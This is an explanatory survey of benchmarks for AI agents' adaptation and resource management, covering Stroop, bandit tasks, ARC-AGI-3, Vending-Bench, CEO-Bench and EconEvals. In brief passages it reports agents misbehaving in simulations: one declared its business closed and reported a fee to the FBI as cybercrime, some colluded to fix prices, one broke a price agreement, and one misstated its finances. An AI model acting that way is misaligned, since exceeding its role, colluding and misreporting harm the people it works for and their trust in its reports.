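An agent may stick to an old rule because it hasn't noticed the change, or because it has noticed but can't hold back its old response. The second seems to fit the Turn Bench model that kept building a farm it had called a mistake. Psychologists often measure the ability to hold back a response, called inhibition, with the Stroop test, in which a person names the ink color of a word such as "red" printed in blue. The rule stays the same throughout the test, so it doesn't measure adaptation as a whole.

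Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave language models lists of color words printed in conflicting colors and found that the models failed as the lists grew longer. PNAS Nexus published the research in 2026. According to Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, the models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on long lists. In an example from the journal's press release, *AI fails classic attention test*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received an image of ten such words with no instructions. It recognized the Stroop test but named only seven of the ten colors correctly.

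Patel and colleagues conclude that the attention mechanism in these models lacks executive control. The effect of list length alone can't establish this, because a model can also lose its place in a long list. The comparison that isolates inhibition is between words that match their ink and words that don't. *CogBattery* (2026) makes that comparison in a text version of the test:

| | Accuracy, matching words | Accuracy, conflicting words | Conflicting trials answered with the word itself |
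|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 93% | 56% | 38% |
| People | 98% | 93% | 4% |

This is good evidence of interference in the models tested, though the interference was much smaller in those with at least 27 billion parameters. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found a similar effect in the flanker task, in which the player responds to the middle letter of a string and ignores its neighbors. Accuracy was near-perfect when the neighbors called for the same response as the middle letter, and about 40% to 60% when they called for a different one.

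But the larger models did better than people on another test of inhibition, the go/no-go task, where the player has to respond to some items and hold back on others. None of the nine larger models in *CogBattery* responded when it should have held back, while people did so 21% of the time. The text version removes the time pressure that makes people slip, so a perfect score may not require any inhibition. Similarly, a program that reads only the ink color would get a perfect score on the Stroop test without having an impulse to suppress, so passing these tests is weaker evidence about inhibition than failing them.

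### Exploring and exploiting

An agent in an unknown environment has to discover what works before it has any rule to change. Researchers often study this with a bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The player has a limited number of plays on several machines, each with an unknown chance of paying out. Exploiting means choosing the machine that has paid best so far, and exploring means trying another to learn more about it. A player who never explores may miss the best machine, but constant exploring wastes plays on bad ones.

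There are good fixed formulas for this problem. A standard one gives each machine the index

index = average payout + √(2 ln t / n)

where *t* is the total number of plays so far and *n* is the number on that machine. The player always picks the machine with the highest index. Suppose machine A has paid out on 60% of 50 plays and machine B on one of two. A's index is 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00 and B's is 0.50 + 1.99 = 2.49, so the formula tries B again. As plays on B accumulate, its bonus shrinks and its record counts for more.

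In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 simple bandit tasks, which involve choosing repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. The prompt contained the instructions and the history of plays. Of the many setups they tried, the only one that explored satisfactorily was GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning and a summary of each option's results prepared by other software. In many of the other runs, the model stopped choosing the best option early and never went back to it. These results don't reveal much about current models, but they show that an apparent failure to explore can partly be a failure to keep track of past results.

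A bandit task is also a very limited test of exploration, because the player already knows the available actions and the goal. A high score may only mean that a model has learned the formula.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 removes most of that information. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026 as a set of 135 small video games. The foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can use up to five keys, an undo command and sometimes a click. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols.

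A player might press each key, see that one moves a square, run into a wall, and find that touching a certain shape changes the square's color. The player then has to guess the goal, plan a route, and use what it has learned on the next level. The score therefore combines exploration, building a model of the game, choosing a goal, and planning, without measuring each separately.

What counts is the number of actions compared with people. *VISTA* (2026), which introduces a harness for these games and uses the official scorer, gives the score for a completed level as

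S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where *a* is the agent's number of actions and *h* is the human baseline. (The formula printed in the foundation's report puts the limit of 1.15 inside the square, but the text describes a maximum of 115%, which agrees with *VISTA*.) If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 would get 1%. In practice, official runs stop at five times the human median, where a level is worth only 4%.

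Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they have weights of 1 to 5. An agent that matches the baseline on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the next two and then gets stuck has a game score of

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%

even though it finished three of the five levels. A low score can thus mean that an agent got nowhere, or that it solved much of a game inefficiently.

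### The human baseline

Ten members of the public tried each game, without instructions or practice. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, in 90-minute sessions. They received $115 to $140 for taking part and $5 for each game they solved. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level.

The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games. This means that someone can solve each game, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all. On some games, eight of the ten people may have failed.

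The baseline for each level also includes only the people who completed it. The foundation ranks them by number of actions and uses the middle person's count, or the higher of the middle two counts if an even number of people finished. If ten people try a level and only two finish, in 60 and 90 actions, the baseline is 90, and the other eight people have no effect on it. An agent that needs 80 actions would beat that baseline. A score of 100% therefore means matching typical successful players, which is harder than matching an average person.

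### From under 1% to 100%

| Date in 2026 | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Grok 4.20 | Launch test, no tools provided | 0.1% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | Launch test, no tools provided | 0.2% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Launch test, no tools provided | 0.4% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Launch test, no tools provided | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
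| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |

After the launch, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared the models' actions with their written reasoning and found three common failures. The models often understood what a single action did but didn't turn it into a general rule. They mistook the game for another one from their training data. Sometimes they completed a level without learning how the game worked, so the success didn't help them on the next level. This analysis is more useful than the scores for identifying which part of adaptation failed.

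The two entries for GPT-6 Astra use the same model with different harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that two such settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

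TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison between Astra and Sol is 62.7% to 7.8%, with both models on the Standard harness, rather than the 99.9% to 7.8% given in many reports. That is still a large improvement in a few months.

The adapter's effect also shows how much exploration depends on memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 98.4% at medium reasoning effort with the adapter and 62.7% at maximum effort without it. Losing its reasoning between turns hurt the model far more than thinking less did. People keep their thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapter arguably matches the conditions of the human test more closely, but the Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions.

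R&D World reports that, with the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels it completed, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. According to ARC Prize, Astra did this by writing down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the state and plan moves. This is strong evidence that the model, with a suitable harness, can learn an unfamiliar game from its own actions.

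### Could a fixed strategy win at ARC-AGI-3?

Random play rarely solves a level. The foundation ran up to a million random actions in each game and required that they solve no level after the first. It also capped the chance of random play solving a level at 1 in 10,000, though it tolerates some lucky wins on the easy opening levels.

A systematic search can do better. StochasticGoose, which won a preview competition in 2025 with 12.58%, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, then tried those. In the main 2026 competition, the system that came second at the June milestone included fixed rules for clicking. It favored small, rare-colored shapes that looked like buttons, and stopped clicking on types of object that never reacted (ARC Prize, 2026). Such rules help with exploring, but a person supplied them. The eventual winner, Tufa Labs, reached 72.56%,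 according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). At the milestone, that team had said its model did worse with hand-crafted tools than when left to improvise.

Memorized solutions are a greater risk. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on the 25 public games by replaying human moves, to show that results on those games prove nothing. It bases official scores on private games that differ from the public ones. A harness built for known games can also fail on new ones. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another.

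Even when the test games are private, a developer could train a model on huge numbers of similar games. The foundation believes this happened with its earlier puzzle tests. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the test's numbering of colors in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the numbering. A model with such practice would still be adapting to each new game, but its score would be weaker evidence of how it handles an unfamiliar job.

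### Recovering from a failed action

To recover from a failed action, an agent has to notice the failure, work out why it happened, and try something else. The best-known tests give little direct evidence of how well agents do this. ARC-AGI-3 counts wrong moves and the moves needed to correct them in the same total as all other moves, and DSGBench's adaptive learning score depends on win rates.

The version of the Iowa gambling task in Reflection-Bench comes closer. The model picks one of four decks of cards, is shown how much it won or lost, and can then keep or change its choice. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 80.8, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stuck with risky choices and scored 37.0 when it could answer freely. It scored 71.6 when told to answer directly, so its low score may reflect a tendency more than an inability. A program could satisfy the part of the score for immediate choices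 by keeping its choice after every gain and switching after every loss, so only the part for long-term earnings requires learning which decks are good.

*FD-Bench* (Zhu, Zheng and Jin, 2025), a paper from the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference, reports that performance fell by more than 50% when the environment changed by itself. The test uses 500 rooms on a grid, with walls, moving obstacles, harmless distractions such as rats and dust, and a fire that spreads at different speeds in different directions. The model sees the first six rounds and then has to give a path to the target. In the static version, nothing moves after those rounds. In the dynamic version, the fire keeps spreading and the obstacles keep moving, so a corridor that looks clear may be on fire by the time the model gets there.

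| Model | Success, static | Success, dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.8% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4 | 74.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The headline figure comes from only two models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, which lost 66 and 69 percentage points. The other six could hardly solve the static version, so their results don't measure the effect of change. All eight models are from 2024 or earlier.

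Zhu and colleagues also tested each step separately, giving the model the correct answers to the earlier steps. GPT-4 was good at identifying which moving things mattered (90 out of 100) but poor at working out how the fire spread (21) and predicting where it would be three rounds later (38). Even when GPT-4 received the correct predictions and only had to find a path, it succeeded just 13.4% of the time. Most of the drop from 74.8% therefore seems to come from difficulty planning a route through a changing grid, rather than from failing to notice or predict the change.

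The researchers kept only rooms where the fire changes the length of the shortest path, so a program that ignored the fire and took the shortest route would usually fail. A standard search program with advance information about how the fire spreads could solve every room, and the researchers used one to find the correct answers. That program wouldn't need to adapt, because it would have all the information it needs before its first move.

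The models also gave their whole path at once, so they could not respond when something went wrong. *FD-Bench* therefore tests whether a model can plan for a change it should expect, not whether it can recover from a failure. A recovery test could use the same rooms but let the agent move one square at a time and, in some runs, block a corridor after the agent had set off. The evaluator could then count how many more moves the agent made than in a run where the corridor stayed open. A program that always took the next-shortest route might still pass, so the failures would need different causes, such as a locked door that needs a key or a command that didn't go through and only needs repeating.

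## How is resource management tested, and what have the tests found?

None of the psychological lists of abilities includes resource management, but psychologists have studied how people manage limited money, workers and materials since the 1970s. They simulated towns and companies on a computer, put volunteers in charge, and disagreed for decades about what the results measured. Benchmark developers now give agents very similar businesses to run, and much of that disagreement applies to their tests too.

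### Running a town and a shirt factory

In an intelligence test, the questions are short and clear, and nothing changes while the person thinks. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner's group built computer simulations, known as microworlds, to study less tidy problems. The most elaborate was Lohhausen, a small town with more than 2,000 variables. Students acted as mayor for ten simulated years, which took ten hours. *Complex Problem Solving* (2017), which Dörner wrote with the psychologist Joachim Funke, explains that such systems are hard because the variables affect one another and change on their own, the player can't see all of them, and the goals conflict.

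Staying calm and switching easily between close analysis and a broader view predicted who did well in the Lohhausen simulation, but intelligence tests did not. In complex simulations generally, some people reacted only to the latest figures, and others jumped from one topic to the next. Under pressure, people tended to take more risks, break more rules and test fewer of their assumptions.

The pioneers of this research took the missing correlation with intelligence as a sign of a separate ability. A duller explanation is that one run of a complicated simulation gives a noisy score, and noise hides correlations:

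observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

A true correlation of 0.5 will appear as only about 0.26 if the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9 and a single simulation run has a reliability of 0.3.

Süß and Kretzschmar (2018), in *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, reduced this problem in a study of 137 Berlin students, who ran a simulated shirt factory, Tailorshop, twice. The player sets variables such as prices and wages, and the software calculates the effects month by month. The researchers ranked students by total assets after 12 simulated months and added each student's ranks from the two runs. Results in the two runs correlated at 0.67, so the scores measured something fairly stable.

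| Measured before the scored runs | Correlation with factory score |
|---|---|
| General intelligence | 0.22 |
| Reasoning | 0.34 |
| General knowledge of economics | 0.36 |
| Knowledge of how this factory works | 0.51 |

Once the analysis accounted for knowledge, reasoning had no clear direct effect. It seemed to help mainly because students who reasoned well already knew more about the factory. Süß and Kretzschmar conclude that there is too little evidence for a separate ability to solve complex problems.

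Kyllonen, Anguiano Carrasco and Kell (2017), in *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)*, similarly say that fluid ability, the capacity to reason about new problems, can largely account for complex problem solving if the latter is defined narrowly. They also cite a meta-analysis of more than 13,000 people that found a correlation with intelligence of 0.34 for large microworlds and 0.59 for much smaller systems.

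Those smaller systems, such as an unfamiliar ticket machine, suited school testing because they are quick and give more reliable scores. Funke warned that they might "run the danger of becoming minimal valid systems". In *When Less Is Less*, developers of both kinds of test doubted that the small ones measure anything as broad as complex problem solving. *Sometimes More is Too Much* replied that comparisons of the two kinds had rested more on opinion than on data. Designers of business tests for agents face the same choice. Vending-Bench and CEO-Bench are closer to Tailorshop, and EconEvals is closer to the ticket machine.

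### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent a simulated vending machine and $500, and charges it a fee of $2 a day. The agent looks up products, orders them from suppliers by email, and tells a second agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Software calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the variety on offer. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is net worth, which consists of cash, money still in the machine, and unsold stock valued at what the agent paid for it.

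Each model had five runs. As a baseline, one person who didn't know the task played for five hours. These are results from early 2025, so they are now history:

| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
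| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the person by a wide margin on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing. The trouble usually began when an agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, before the goods arrived later that day. A person would probably have checked again in the afternoon, but many agents treated the failed attempt as a catastrophe. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In one o3-mini run, the model typed its tool calls as ordinary text, which had no effect, for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money.

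In most of these failures, the agents had lost track of the facts rather than misallocated money. Backlund and Petersson designed the benchmark to measure this kind of long-term coherence, making each step simple so that the difficulty would come from the length of the run. A full memory doesn't explain the failures well, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its memory filled up.

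In its most profitable run, Claude kept ordering new goods instead of using what it had in storage, so its stock kept growing. This mistake doesn't show in the score, which is net worth, because $1,000 of unsold drinks counts as $1,000 even if nobody will ever buy them. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more than the original $500 in cash, and it wasn't the run with the highest net worth.

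Vending-Bench 2 avoids this problem by scoring the final bank balance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a run that lasts a full simulated year and includes adversarial suppliers and late deliveries. In early 2026, according to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and finished with an average of just over $8,000, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged just under $5,500. Andon Labs, which makes the benchmark, has estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. These agents could evidently keep a business going for a year, but they earned only a small fraction of that estimate.

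In another version, agents compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports an August test with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Claude had the highest average balance, at $11,182. This figure isn't comparable with the solo results, because competitors affect each other's sales and these agents discussed prices by email.

### CEO-Bench

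*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has agents run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research, rents computing capacity and negotiates with large clients, using 34 tools and a database with 19 tables. The score is the cash left on the last day, and a run ends in bankruptcy if cash falls below zero.

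Good management is hard here because costs come before revenue. The agent can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from cancellations, complaints and sales. A competitor also keeps raising customers' expectations. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better.

| | Final cash, best of three runs | Bankruptcies |
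|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | None | 3 of 3 |
| Rule-based program | $15.8 million | Not reported |

Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that up to $2.2 billion was available to earn in the simulation. Even the best of the agents they tested earned less than a program that kept its prices fixed, concentrated on a few customer groups and adjusted computing capacity to recent use. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the researchers chose the program's settings by trying many combinations in the simulation, while the agents had no practice runs. It still shows that a high score doesn't require much adaptation. Newer models than those tested are now available.

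Reporting the best of three runs flatters erratic agents. If an agent goes bankrupt two times out of three, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, the chance that at least one of three runs survives is

1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70%

whereas someone who ran the agent once would have a 33% chance. Counting its two bankruptcies as zero, GPT-5.6 Sol's average was about $3.8 million. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but even its best run lost almost two thirds of the starting money. Whether it managed resources better or worse than GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how much the owner minds losing everything.

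Scoring by final cash also affects which strategies look good. Claude Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base early and had no customers left by the middle of its best run. GPT-5.6 Sol wound its customer base down to zero by day 420. Running a company down for cash makes sense when the simulation ends on day 500, but a real owner would also care what the company was worth after that. CEO-Bench's score leaves out the value of a business that would keep earning. Vending-Bench's first score erred in the other direction by overvaluing assets that might never sell.

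Some of the other metrics come closer to measuring resource management than the score does. Each customer group responds best to one advertising channel, which the agent has to discover. Chen and colleagues calculated what share of each agent's advertising money went to the best channel. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did better than the 20% expected from guessing, and three weaker models did worse. The two Claude models also made smaller errors when forecasting their cash four weeks ahead. The measure of planning is less convincing, because it counts how often the word "if" appears in an agent's memos.

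In a shorter test of 50 days, no model finished with more money than it started with. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign that models struggle even with short-term goals. But research takes days or weeks to pay off and customers pay in billing cycles, so 50 days may be too short for almost anyone to recover an investment. Running the rule-based program for 50 days would help show whether the test is too short.

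### EconEvals

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) uses much simpler businesses, for which the best possible result can be calculated. An agent has 100 turns to learn how an unfamiliar environment works. In scheduling, it assigns workers to tasks without knowing the preferences involved, and it learns of some worker-task pairs in which each side would prefer the other to its current match. In pricing, it sets prices while customers' sensitivity to them shifts in a regular pattern. In procurement, it buys equipment within a budget without knowing how effective each product is.

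The procurement formula multiplies the totals for different categories of equipment. With two categories, the number of workers a purchase can support is

workers = √(total effectiveness in category 1 × total effectiveness in category 2)

Suppose the budget is $12. Products A and B belong to the first category and cost $1 and $2 each, and product C belongs to the second and costs $2. Their hidden effectiveness scores are 1, 3 and 2. The agent could proceed like this:

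| Turn | Purchase | Calculation | Workers supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of B | √(18 × 0) | 0 |
| 2 | 6 of A, 3 of C | √(6 × 6) | 6.0 |
| 3 | 4 of A, 1 of B, 3 of C | √(7 × 6) | 6.5 |
| 4 | 3 of B, 3 of C | √(9 × 6) | 7.3 |

The first turn fails because the agent bought nothing in one category. In the third turn, the agent moves $2 from A to B and changes nothing else, so the improvement shows that B is better value. The fourth purchase is the best possible. If the agent had stopped after turn 2, it would have scored 6/7.35, or 82%. The hard version has 100 products in ten categories, and some deals require a minimum purchase or charge an upfront fee.

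This is more like exploring in a bandit task than running a shop. The agent gets its full budget back every turn, and only its best purchase counts, so a bad one just wastes a turn. In Vending-Bench, the same mistake would leave less money for the next order.

Fish and colleagues tested eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best in procurement and pricing, and GPT-5 did best in scheduling. On the hard versions of these tasks, scores rose with release date by about 41 percentage points a year in procurement, 50 in scheduling and 18 in pricing. Gemini averaged 99.6% on the hard version of procurement, so that task is nearly solved.

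Model rankings differ across the three tasks. The reasoning model o4-mini came third in procurement but fifth in scheduling and sixth in pricing. Fish and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of calculation that procurement involves. Similarly, Süß and Kretzschmar found that numerical reasoning predicted success in the shirt factory better than general intelligence did. A budgeting score may therefore reflect arithmetic ability as much as any skill specific to managing resources.

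### Separating preferences from skill

Many resource decisions have no single right answer. Suppose a manager has ten jobs to assign, and one worker produces $10 per job while another produces $6. Giving every job to the more productive worker produces $100, and splitting the jobs evenly produces $80. An agent that splits the jobs evenly may be favoring fairness over output, or it may have failed to identify the more productive worker.

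Fish and colleagues' "litmus tests" use three scores to tell these cases apart. The litmus score measures how the agent trades one goal against another, here output against equal treatment. The competency score measures how well it does on the same or a very similar task with only one goal, such as producing as much as possible. The reliability score measures how consistent its choices are. If the agent reaches $100 when output is the only goal and consistently chooses an even split when equality is also a goal, the split is probably a preference. If it reaches only $80 under both conditions, its choice is weak evidence of what it prefers.

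Of the other two litmus tests, one measures patience, meaning the choice between money now and more money later, and the other measures whether competing sellers collude. Recent models mostly had high competency and reliability scores, so their choices were meaningful. Fish and colleagues also repeated the patience test with 36 different wordings and found that the wording had little effect on the litmus score. An evaluator would need this kind of evidence before describing an agent that hoards cash as cautious rather than incompetent.

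### The agent's own steps, tokens and time

An agent also uses up resources of its own. Each tool call takes time, and each token of reasoning costs money. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths use the term resource rationality for the idea that good thinking takes its own cost into account. A mind with limited time shouldn't look for the best answer at any price. It should keep thinking only while the expected improvement is worth more than the effort:

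net value of more thought = expected result with it − expected result without it − its cost

According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary of the benchmark, agents in Vending-Bench 2 pay $100 per million tokens they write. At that price, an agent that used 10,000 tokens to compare two suppliers would pay $1. Suppose the comparison had a 30% chance of finding a $20 saving. The expected gain would be $6, so the comparison would be worth making. With a possible saving of only $2, the expected gain would be 60 cents, which is less than the $1 cost, so the agent should place the order without comparing.

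Charging for tokens includes this trade-off in the score but doesn't measure it separately. A low balance could mean that an agent thought too much, thought too little, or bought the wrong drinks. The original Vending-Bench had a similar complication because it limited messages rather than days, so an agent that used fewer messages per day had more days to sell. The human run covered 67 simulated days, and o3-mini's longest run covered 222.

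CEO-Bench, by contrast, lets agents take as many turns as they like, and Chen and colleagues set every model to its highest reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.8's best run cost $348 in model fees, while GPT-5.6 Sol's cost $153 and earned far more. A budget tests resource management only if it is tight enough to force a choice, and deducting these fees would barely change the scores because the company starts with $1 million.

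More resources don't always help. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini a memory of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with more memory. They also cite research by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which language models gained much less than people did from extra time on AI research tasks. Both results concern older models. In CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took far fewer turns per simulated day in the coding harnesses Claude Code and Codex than in the benchmark's own harness, and they earned less. Too little effort may explain the result, though Chen and colleagues suspect the cause was instructions written for software work.

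A direct test would give an agent the same mixture of easy and hard problems under several budgets and tell it the budget each time. An agent that manages its effort well should use little of the budget on easy problems, save the rest for hard ones it can solve, and give up on those it can't. *TRIAGE*, which constrains resources, is closer to this test than any of the business simulations.

### What final profit leaves out

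Profit doesn't measure resource management alone, because it also depends on many other abilities. In Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini sold 38% more items than the human participant but ended with less money because its prices were too low. Other agents failed because they misread a delivery date. In CEO-Bench, GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million partway through its best run but only $33,000 at the end. Bad spending, bad forecasting or a slow response to the market could explain the drop.

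Dishonesty can also raise profits. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices in the competitive version of Vending-Bench 2. In the August test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. An agent that refused to fix prices, or kept its promises, could manage its money just as well but finish with less. Chen and colleagues note that a language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench, so an agent may profit from promises that no real supplier would believe.

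Newer simulations have begun to measure more than the final balance. *AutoVend* (2026) argues that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and it scores operations at individual vending sites. It also describes E-Commerce Bench, which reports results for several aspects of running online stores, and Business Arena, which traces gains and losses to particular actions.

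Another way to narrow the test is to tell the agent what it would otherwise have to discover. Kyllonen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people's fluid ability was strongly related to their control of a simulated system when they knew how its parts were connected, and only weakly when they didn't. An evaluator could do the same by giving agents the effectiveness scores in EconEvals. An agent that buys well once it has the scores was probably having trouble with exploration, while one that still neglects a whole category has trouble dividing a budget.

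Evaluators can also vary how scarce the resource is. Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with starting balances of $100, $500 and $2,500. Compared with the $500 runs, sales were much lower at $100 and only slightly higher at $2,500. Comparing how much different agents' results worsen when money is tight would be more informative about resource management than comparing their profits at $500. But because results vary so much between runs, this would take many more than five runs per balance.

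## Does a profile tell us more than a single score?

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, gives the example of a system with four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task that requires them at levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because its second ability is two levels below what the task needs. Someone who saw only the averages, 2.25 for the system and 1.25 for the task, would expect it to succeed.

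This example shows most of the advantages of a profile over a single score. A developer can see from the profile why the system failed and what to improve. A buyer with many similar tasks can choose a system with a lower average but a stronger second ability. The profile also keeps the system's best ability, at level 4, from masking the weakness that matters here.

A profile has these advantages only if abilities vary separately across models. If every model that planned well also adapted and remembered equally well, a profile would list the same score under several names. Several groups have looked for separate abilities in models' test scores, and most found that one dimension dominates.

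### DeepMind's method

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind propose building a profile in three stages. First, evaluators test the system on many tasks for each of the ten faculties. Each task should isolate one ability and stay private, so that its answers don't end up in training data, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in difficulty and format, because otherwise a system that is unusually good at multiple-choice questions could look good at everything.

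Second, a baseline group of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues chose this group because real work draws on abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and with schooling. The choice affects every score, since the same system would look weaker compared with engineers and stronger compared with a group that included children.

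Third, evaluators express the system's score on each faculty as a percentile of this group, which gives the faculties the common scale that DSGBench lacks. Suppose a system solves 40% of the planning problems and 80% of the memory problems, while most people solve 30% of the planning problems and 90% of the memory problems. The system is better than most people at planning and worse than most at memory, even though its raw score is higher on memory.

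Percentiles can still mislead when a reader combines them. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few individual people are above the median on all ten. If scores are normally distributed and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, which is close to what psychologists find between human mental tests, the share of people above the median on all *n* faculties is

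1 / (n + 1)

or one person in 11 when there are ten. Being "above the median everywhere" is therefore a much harder standard than being as capable as a typical adult.

Burnell and colleagues identify three main sources of uncertainty in a profile. First, the tasks may be too few, too similar or badly worded. Second, they may fail to isolate the faculty they are meant to test, or the model may have seen the answers in training. Third, a system's results can vary widely when it repeats the same task. Repeating the test reduces only the third source, so a score with a narrow margin of error may still reflect something other than the intended faculty. The human sample also adds error. With 100 people, a percentile near the median has a standard error of about five points.

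The paper illustrates the method with hypothetical systems, so it doesn't show how much real profiles vary.

### How many abilities do test scores reveal?

Factor analysis can help show whether separate scores carry separate information. As in Miyake's study of students, it starts from the correlations between tests, but here the test-takers are language models. If two tests have only one ability in common, the correlation between them should be

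r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ are how strongly each test depends on that ability. Four tests that each depend on it with a strength of 0.8 should all correlate at 0.64. Suppose instead that two planning tests correlate at 0.64, and so do two memory tests, but planning and memory correlate at only 0.1. One factor can't reproduce that pattern, but two can. Researchers look for a small number of factors that reproduces the correlations reasonably well.

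The DeepMind paper's first author also led the earliest study of this kind on language models. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analyzed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, such as summarizing news articles and solving arithmetic problems. They found three factors that together explained 82% of the variation in scores, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next word).

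The best evidence that the factors were distinct came from instruction tuning, which trains models to follow instructions. Instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modeling (−0.50), differences that a single score would average out.

However, 29 models is a very small sample for factor analysis. According to Kearns, one standard measure of how well the factors fit the data was 0.70, below the usual minimum of 0.90. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which account for almost four fifths of the variation in its scores. They scored 3.58 and 3.11, while no other model scored above 1.04. A second statistical method, better suited to small samples, found nearly the same three factors, but it used the same 29 models.

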